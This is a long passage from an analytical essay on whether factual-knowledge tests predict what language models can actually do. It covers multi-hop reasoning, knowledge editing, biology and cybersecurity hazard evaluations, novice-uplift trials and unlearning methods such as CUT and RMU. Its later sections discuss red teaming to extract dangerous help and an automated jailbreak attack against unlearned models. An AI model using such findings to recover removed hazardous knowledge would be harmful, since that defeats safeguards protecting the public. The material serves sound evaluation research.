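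A year is an easy condition because reference works print it beside the fact. A model may therefore have stored "the 1937 Nobel Prize in Literature" as a single subject, which makes the fact an ordinary triple. The amount of sugar in a bread dough is a harder condition, because people who write about failed loaves often don't mention it. Neither Greenblatt's questions nor *MQuAKE* vary a practical condition like this, so they are at best indirect evidence about whether a model could advise a baker.

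### The compositionality gap

The rubidium question is also a two-hop question, in which one fact is needed to find the next. In its simplest form, a two-hop question joins two triples, (s, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, o), and leaves out the linking entity b. Answering "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" requires knowing that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971, but the question doesn't mention Boyne.

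A model that gets this wrong may lack one of the facts, or it may have both and fail to combine them. In 2023, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure that separates these cases, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model misses among those for which it knows both single facts:

gap = 1 − (questions answered correctly, both facts known) / (questions with both facts known)

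Suppose a tester has 100 two-hop questions. The model correctly recalls the first fact for 80 questions, the second for 80, and both for 65. It answers 26 of those 65 correctly and misses 39, so the gap is 39/65, or 60%. The other 35 questions don't count because the model lacks at least one of the facts it would need to combine. A fact probe would score this model at 80%, and nobody could calculate the 60% gap from that score.

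Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap for a range of models by showing each one ten solved examples and then a test item. Most of the models had to answer immediately. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the chat version of the largest model showed no improvement over the 70-billion-parameter model. These figures combine four tasks. Only two are about facts, and one of the others is to give the Spanish translation of an English word's opposite.

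The gap was smaller for models that think before answering. It was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, so thinking may not explain the whole improvement. It is a little surprising that any gap remained, since a model that can write down "John Boyne" has turned the problem into two ordinary fact questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones with thinking on probably miss fewer questions.

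A right answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model might give it just because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues left out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

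Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the linking entity inside Llama 3 3B by using the model's own output step to turn the hidden state at each layer into a ranked list of words. When the model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared partway through the layers. But when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The model may have learned a direct association between films and years, or it may have represented the director in a form that this method can't read.

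### Why knowing both facts is not enough

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap in a controlled setting. It uses Allen-Zhu and Li's method, training small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthday and employer, and named one friend and one enemy. After training, the models answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Models with six times as many parameters did no better.

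The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text, in eight different mixtures. The best mixture raised accuracy on two-hop questions about those people to 76%. For people who had appeared only in ordinary biographies, accuracy never rose above 2%. When the added statements named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2% even for the people they described. It rose to 54% when the statements left the friend out, and to 71% when the researchers wrote those statements as triples.

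Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions supports this, since it stayed at 1 or 2% whatever the researchers added. But real documents often mention related facts together, and the researchers acknowledge that this might teach models to combine facts in a way that the study's biographies couldn't.

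Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside an eight-layer model trained on made-up symbols. The training text contained every individual fact, plus two-hop examples that used only some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the training examples had used the second fact. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, regardless of the first fact.

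To illustrate their explanation, suppose the model has learned that Anna's mother is Berta and that Berta was born in Ghent, and someone asks where Anna's mother was born. The lower layers identify Berta by about layer 5, which leaves the upper layers to find her birthplace. But when the model learned Berta's birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers did the lookup, and the upper layers only had to convert the result into the word "Ghent". The upper layers never learned to look up Berta's birthplace, so the model knows the fact but can't use it in the upper layers, where answering the question requires it.

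Two repairs support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the single facts, using hidden states instead of words as input. Two-hop accuracy rose substantially, even though the extra training included no two-hop examples. In the other, they built a looped model that runs the same four layers twice, so the second pass can use the same lookups as the first. This model learned to answer every type of two-hop question.

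Facts may be less tied to one place in larger models. Given the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found, the upper layers may sometimes have a usable copy of the second fact. That might be why real models can answer many two-hop questions that these small ones can't, but this is only a guess.

A model can also lose the ability to combine facts that it can still recall. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed looped models that feed the linking entity into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. They tested these models on two-hop questions whose linking entities had never played that role in training. When trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, the most successful design reached a peak accuracy of 78% on average. Its accuracy usually fell later in training, in some runs a long way, but the model could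 still recall both facts, so a fact probe would not have detected the decline.

Standard models and a plain looped model never got above 1.2% on the same questions, although looping succeeded in the eight-layer study. The results may differ because Zhang and Chen used only two or four two-hop examples per fact. They note that plain looped models can succeed with many more.

All these models are tiny and learned from artificial text. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each, mostly from web pages. The test put all the facts in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything from their parameters. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more linked people's birth years, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to give Bob's birth year.

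When a prompt stated a person's birth year directly, the models gave it correctly at least 99% of the time. On the two-hop version, almost every model scored within five points of 33.3%, the score expected from picking one of the three years at random. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, reaching about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt.

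Allen-Zhu tested these models before the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and acknowledges that larger ones may learn the skill. The result is still hard to attribute to missing knowledge, because the models' input contained everything they needed in six short sentences.

How a model learned its facts also seems to affect whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that they couldn't have memorised the combined answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. A model may therefore pass a probe for a recently learned fact and still have difficulty combining it with other new facts.

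### Two, three and more hops in recent models

The strongest recent models are much better at combining separate facts, even without thinking. Greenblatt chained largely unrelated facts, mostly through numbers, so that a model was unlikely to have seen the final answer alongside the start of the question. Some tests added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, much like the repeated "Let me think." that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall single facts.

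| Model, without thinking | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Newer models weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4 beat Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures are accuracies, not compositionality gaps, but they put an upper limit on the gap. If Gemini knew both facts whenever it answered correctly, its two-hop gap with filler is at most 40%, because the gap excludes questions it missed for lack of a fact. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's thinking. Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and counted any response with visible thinking as wrong, but a little hidden thinking may have remained.

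A model can combine facts correctly every time on one question and fail every time on a similar one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both added the atomic number of uranium to Leonhard Euler's age at death correctly in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt also asked for the name of the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong all 128 times. Opus evidently knew Euler's age at death, and it almost certainly knew the number of faces on a cube and the elements' atomic numbers.

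In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani tested two newer OpenAI models on questions with more steps. The longest version of one question starts with Albert Einstein's birth city, then goes to the longest river through it, the national capital furthest down that river, the inventor the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Subramani also asked shorter versions that start partway through this sequence.

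| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The last two versions differ only in whether the question uses "Ulm" or "the birth city of Albert Einstein". Astra's accuracy was 62% with "Ulm" and 20% with the longer phrase. Yet Astra would surely give Einstein's birthplace correctly on a fact probe, where it would be one of the easiest items.

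Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops without thinking, and Sol two or three. The estimate comes from an informal test of 24 of Subramani's own questions, most of them run 20 times on each model. The table shows a question that Subramani found especially instructive. OpenAI recorded no thinking for any of the answers. Subramani suspects that Astra does well because it uses a looped design, which would fit the repair that worked in the eight-layer model. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is simply more intelligent.

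### Edited facts and their consequences

Editing a fact inside a model gives a cleaner test because researchers know which fact changed and what else should change with it. *MQuAKE* started from chains of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time. One chain links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The researchers made two edits, changing the film's creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and the university's location to Beijing. The edited model should then answer "Beijing" when asked which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in.

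Before any edits, GPT-J could recall every fact needed for the chained questions but answered only 40.5% of them, a gap of 59.5%, even though the researchers gave credit if it got any of three wordings right. They then edited the facts with MEMIT, which extends the ROME method to many facts and several layers. GPT-J could recall 96.2% of the edited facts, and for 91.3% of the questions it could recall every fact in the new chain. But it answered only 7.0% of all the questions, so the gap was at least 92% among those whose facts it could recall. Letting it write out its steps raised its accuracy from 7.0% to 11.8%.

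Edits may fail on such questions because ROME and its successors store each new fact under a vector computed from the subject's name. The question about *WALL-E* doesn't mention the University of Glasgow, so the model may never produce the vector that would retrieve the edit. Zhong and colleagues got much better results without changing the model's parameters. They kept the edited facts in a separate list and had the model split each question into parts and check each answer against the list.

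*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a test that covers more kinds of consequence. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then answer that Carminowe's sibling is Prince. It should include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do, and name Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). Other questions check that the edit still works when a question uses Prince's full name, and that it doesn't change the model's answers about his real sister and his mother.

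Across 5,000 edits, the editing methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it. Larger models did better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the model, worked best, which again suggests that the problem is how these methods write facts into the parameters.

Editing methods have improved since then, but mostly on the edited facts themselves. In *SUIT* (2025), Park, Kim and Jo introduce a method of the same name, which produced the new answer for 99.7% of edits in one test on Llama 3. They also tested SUIT, MEMIT and another recent method, AlphaEdit, on 100 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects.

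| What the question tests | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence (Carminowe's sibling) | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Edited fact comes first (professions of Prince's siblings) | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Edited fact comes second (siblings of the label's founder) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same subject under another name | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |

The 0% scores are consistent with the idea that an edit works only when the question names the edit's subject. The newer methods correctly answer about half of the questions of the second type, which name Prince, but no method correctly answers any of the third type, which don't name him. Scores of exactly 0% and 100% may also mean that those groups contained few questions, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

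Editing is an unnatural way for a model to learn a fact. GPT-J answered 40.5% of chained questions about facts it had learned from ordinary text but only 7.0% after editing, so the lower score is better evidence about the edits than about knowledge in general. The result still matters for checking edits, because a model can give the new answer when asked directly and continue to answer related questions as if the fact had not changed.

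### Facts that no text stated

Models can also infer a fact from many separate training examples, none of which states it. In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning steps. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could identify whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

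The eight-layer model did something similar on a small scale. It eventually answered every unseen combination of two facts correctly when both facts came from the set used in the training examples.

A count of facts can leave out much of what a model can work out by combining them. In Zhang and Chen's artificial world, each group of 500 entities has ten facts per entity, or 5,000 facts. Any fact can lead to ten others, so there are 50,000 two-hop chains, and in general 500 × 10^k chains of k hops. Suppose two models know all 5,000 facts, but only one can combine them into two-hop chains. Both score 100% on a fact probe, but the one that can combine facts can answer 50,000 more questions.

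A wrong answer can be just as misleading. A model that can't recall the age gap between George Frederic Watts and Ellen Terry would fail a question about it, but might still be able to work it out from their birth dates. A score on single facts can therefore understate what a model can work out from the facts it knows, as well as overstate what it can do with them.

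## Whether fact scores predict practical and dangerous capability

A score on a fact test such as WMDP might predict whether a model could help someone do serious harm, even though it measures something else. But the prediction only works if models that know more facts also have more practical skill, and if users can benefit from that skill.

### Where models learn facts and procedures

A model that learned facts and procedures from the same documents would usually have both or neither. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this by tracing the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, back to their training text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple maths problems.

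The direct way to check whether a document mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see if the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the researchers estimated the change with a method called influence functions. The influence of document x on an answer is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and L(x, θ) is its error in predicting the document's text. The Hessian matrix H measures how sharply the model's overall training error curves in each direction. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) approximates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. f is the log-probability of the answer, and its gradient ∇f converts the shift into a change in that log-probability. A document with a high score made the answer more likely.

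The researchers ranked 5 million documents this way for each question and searched the top 500 for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which had more obscure questions. For the maths problems, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even when they counted documents that gave only the intermediate steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the collection did contain documents with the result of a step, but they ranked below the top 500.

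The top documents for the maths problems tended to show how to solve problems of that kind. A formula or code for calculating the slope of a line appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents.

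If this holds more widely, a model could be trained on every fact about a subject but few demonstrations of how to use them, and a fact probe wouldn't detect the problem. But calculating a slope is much simpler than finding out why an experiment failed. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training text, so the study may have missed some influential ones. It covered only the models' general training, but *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) has since applied influence functions to the fine-tuning examples that teach models to reason through maths and code.

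In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that support certain facts, and found that the method often failed to identify those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. With a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. The method did much better on one of the grammar rules they tested, at up to 86%.

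These results cast some doubt on the claim that models learn facts mainly from documents that state them, but less on the contrast between facts and procedures. If the method misses many documents that state a fact, the true figures for factual questions are higher than 55% and 30%, and the contrast is larger. However, the method may also miss documents that contain the answers to maths problems. Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence functions seem to find more abstract connections in larger models, so results from small models may not carry over.

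Evidence from inside models also suggests a split, though a slightly different one. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model's weights most closely tied to memorised text. The edited models got worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but they could still reason logically and answer questions using a supplied text. This result groups arithmetic with facts, while the Cohere study groups it with procedures. Both could be right, because a model may learn the method from demonstrations and still have to recall each sum, as in Anderson's example of column addition.

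Models can also learn some general skills from data that contain no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured exercises before ordinary text. The exercises complemented what the models learned from the text.

### Facts and procedures in cybersecurity

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge directly, using 11,050 questions on 345 cybersecurity topics. They counted an answer as right only if the model gave it in all five attempts, with the correct option in each of the four positions, so lucky guesses rarely counted. The table shows six of the 12 models they tested.

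| Model | Factual | Conceptual | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.2% | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.7% | 92.6% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.4% | 93.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1% | 88.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.0% | 78.5% | 43.1% |

Every model did worse on the procedural questions than on the factual ones, and the weakest model's score fell by almost half. Llama 3.2 3B's 80% on the factual questions greatly overstated its overall competence.

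Yet the factual scores predict the order of the models very well. The correlation between factual and procedural scores is about 0.99 across all 12 models and 0.98 without the weakest one. Each extra point on the factual questions went with about 2.6 points on the procedural ones, so small differences between high factual scores can accompany large differences in procedural scores. This strongly supports using fact scores to rank models. It is less useful for judging whether a particular model has crossed a danger line, because that depends on the model's absolute capability.

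The correlation also comes from models trained on broad text data, where more training and more parameters tend to improve everything at once. There is no reason to expect it to hold for a model whose developer has deliberately removed some facts.

The gap between the columns may depend more on how common a topic is than on whether it is procedural. At least one model scored 90% or more on 46 of the 88 procedural topics, mainly everyday commands and programming languages that are common online. The worst results were for specialist tools. No model reached 80% on 29 topics, 24 of them procedural. The procedural questions also used only multiple choice.

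Missing knowledge did affect practical tasks, however. Wang and colleagues gave models the knowledge they lacked and reported an improvement of up to 84% in correcting the models' earlier mistakes on three existing cybersecurity benchmarks. Anyone who wants a model to do a job well therefore has good reason to care which facts it lacks. All 12 models are now old, and the strongest current ones would probably score much higher on all three kinds of question.

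### Tests of practical judgement

In newer hazard tests, models have to deal with a situation. The best known is probably the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it tests how well a model can help troubleshoot problems in practical virology. The companion Human Pathogens Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge about working with high-priority pathogens. In ProtocolQA, the model receives a published laboratory procedure with a step changed or left out and must say what would fix the faulty result.

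These questions resemble the flat bread dough problem more than the seven facts about yeast. The model reads about something that has gone wrong, sometimes with a picture, and has to work out a likely cause.

The answer format also makes guessing harder. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with four to ten statements per question, and the model must select every true statement and no false ones. With n statements there are 2^n possible selections, so a random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, compared with one time in four on WMDP. Specialists who took the VCT averaged about 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

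Models passed the experts' score some time ago. Zhang and colleagues mention a leading model that outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even in their own areas of specialisation. Code World Model did no better than other open models on the VCT and its companion test, but it roughly matched the specialists on both, so beating the experts no longer distinguishes the most capable models.

A VCT question is still easier than the situation it describes, because the expert who wrote it chose which details to include. A real user, like the baker with the hot milk, may leave out an important one. Researchers have to watch people use the models to find out how much such omissions matter.

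### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether LLMs help novices do biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

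The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety but not how to do the tasks or which of the available materials to use. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed it, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

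The clearest benefit was in growing cells, one of the three core tasks. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Over half of the internet group succeeded, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard for beginners because it relies on tacit knowledge.

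On other measures of partial progress, the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A later analysis combined the tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, but the range includes no effect, and the researchers turned to this analysis because completion rates were so low.

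### A study at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the tasks needed only a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a choice of models, mostly from the first half of 2025.

The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, more than the specialists scored. On the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for the specialists.

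Models made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind those problems, so nobody needed a model to find it, and they suspect this is why the models' advantage disappeared. If so, much of the models' help elsewhere came from finding information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, both of which may have affected the scores.

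Only ten people in the study did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with and without models from one task to the next. Another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. Everyone knew whether they had access to models, and a few people found some of the questions from two of the tests online. None of this seems likely to explain a rise from 5.1% to 27.7%, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

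### What a model knows and what a user can do with it

Even on computer-based tasks, novices often did worse than the models they were using. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, the corresponding scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Perhaps novices asked poor questions or rejected good advice. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

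On one test, Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models did better than either novices or models alone. They scored 27.8% on this set of very hard academic questions, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, this was one of the tests with questions that participants had found online.

The difference between the two studies is probably real. The laboratory study's confidence interval ends at 2.62 and the computer study's starts at 2.63, although the studies used different kinds of ratio. The most obvious explanation is that the computer tasks required only a written answer. Novices could paste in what a model wrote, and the researchers conclude that many did. In the laboratory, novices had to turn the advice into physical work. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because it shows what a technique looks like.

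Laboratory participants also had to decide what to ask. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. In the cell-growing task, heavy users of the models succeeded no more often than light users.

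Some of the shortfall came from the models, which often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials in the core task that involved assembling DNA. The model group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Since the core workflow required success in all three tasks, help with growing cells could make little difference to people who got stuck on the DNA task.

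The researchers had chosen these models partly for their VCT scores. A high score on a test of practical judgement therefore doesn't show that a beginner with the model can do the work, and a high fact score shows even less. But the model may still have the knowledge when beginners do poorly with it, because someone with more training might get much more out of it.

Both studies used mid-2025 models, which are well behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The 5.2% and 6.6% are best read as measuring what beginners could do in one summer with the models they had then.

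### Which tests now carry the decision

In spring 2025, developers used both fact tests and practical tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three safety reports from that period. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro used WMDP and a single-answer version of the VCT. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of ProtocolQA with written answers and longer questions about biological risk. The reports gave little detail about how the companies ran the tests. For any one test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable reporting standards.

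Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 still included questions about weapons knowledge, along with LAB-Bench, practical virology tasks and trials with human users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published that September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists neither the knowledge questions nor LAB-Bench among its tests for biological and chemical risk. However, xAI still compares WMDP scores with its safety thresholds.

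A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Automated tests still matter for this threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, above the specialists' 22.1%, which Anthropic treats as the mark of a notable result. It also passed the 80% mark on each of two long virology tasks. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that the model crosses the threshold, but it applies the matching safeguards anyway.

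A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic calls its automated tests for this threshold "necessary but not sufficient" and gives considerable weight to red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. Experts worked through scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert).

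The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared its help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it useless and gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 doesn't reach the higher threshold. Its reasons include the model's lack of new ideas, its overoptimistic plans, and its habit of building on a user's weak framing instead of challenging it. A fact probe wouldn't detect these failures of judgement. But ratings from so few people are a weak basis for a decision, especially when the chemists disagreed so widely.

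The red teaming also suggests why the same model can help some users more than others. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. If this pattern holds generally, a model's errors protect against misuse by beginners more than misuse by trained scientists.

Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a language model expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without such a specialist beat one of these two on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that recent models can make up for much of a trained biologist's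 lack of specialist knowledge, at least in planning. However, every team used the model, and none had to carry out its plan.

These decisions determine who gets which version of a model. Anthropic released its next pair in November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

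Cybersecurity testers can measure capability more directly, because a model can do the work itself. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the assessment combined benchmarks with expert-led testing, and that in one test the model found previously unknown software flaws and showed that an attacker could exploit them. Testers who have seen a model do this don't need to predict the ability from a fact score. In biology, somebody still has to do the physical work, so testers have to estimate how much a model's answers would help that person.

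## Whether unlearned facts are gone

Developers usually check unlearning with a fact probe, and a large drop in the score looks like proof that the knowledge has gone. But people may read the same drop as support for any of three claims:

- The model no longer says the fact when someone asks for it.
- The model can no longer reach the fact, whatever the wording of the question and however long it thinks.
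- The model no longer stores the fact in its parameters.

An ordinary probe tests only a model's output. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tested in-context unlearning, which adds text to the prompt to stop the model from giving certain answers. With this method, Llama 3 8B got a perfect forgetting score on direct questions, mostly by refusing to answer, even though its parameters were unchanged and still held whatever it had stored about those facts.

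What a developer needs to show about an unlearned fact depends on who has access to the model. If people can only query it through a company's service, it may be enough that no question elicits the fact. If anyone can download the parameters and train them further, the developer would need to show that the model no longer stores the fact, because someone may be able to recover it if it does.

### The method behind the WMDP results

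The Center for AI Safety wanted its models to handle hazardous topics as a novice would. Its first method, CUT, gives the original model pairs of short prompts, such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing". (Penetration testing means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses.) CUT then subtracts the expert prompt's hidden state from the novice prompt's to get a vector h, which points from expert towards novice.

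CUT then trains the model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, such as research papers on the topics that WMDP covers, the training shifts the hidden states at one layer in the direction of h. On ordinary Wikipedia text, it keeps them where they were. The training minimises

‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(y) − M₀(y)‖²

M₀ gives the hidden states of the original model, and M gives those of the model being trained. The inputs x and y are hazardous and ordinary text, respectively. The size of the shift is set by c, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. RMU, CUT's successor, also disturbs the hidden states on hazardous text and protects them on other text.

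The table shows CUT's results on the first release of WMDP. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, and MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
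| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests, so both models lost nearly all their advantage over chance on WMDP but kept most of their general knowledge. The Center said unlearning may be "a concrete path towards reducing malicious use".

The Center also checked whether the knowledge was still present but hidden. Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned models' hidden states picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The Center inferred from this that CUT doesn't just hide the information superficially. An automated attack, which searches for text that makes a model comply, got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions within 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

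These checks support the claim that the model can't easily retrieve the facts, though two questions are a very small sample. They are much weaker evidence that the facts are no longer stored. A classifier reads the hidden states, which CUT trains the model to distort, so it could miss facts that remain in the parameters. CUT also changes the parameters of only three layers, so the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues described could survive.

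The low scores are a little suspicious. After RMU, Zephyr-7B did worse on the biology questions than it would have by always choosing the longest option. Zephyr may never have used that shortcut, but the score and the gibberish both suggest that RMU disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics, whether or not it also removes facts.

### Retraining as a test of storage

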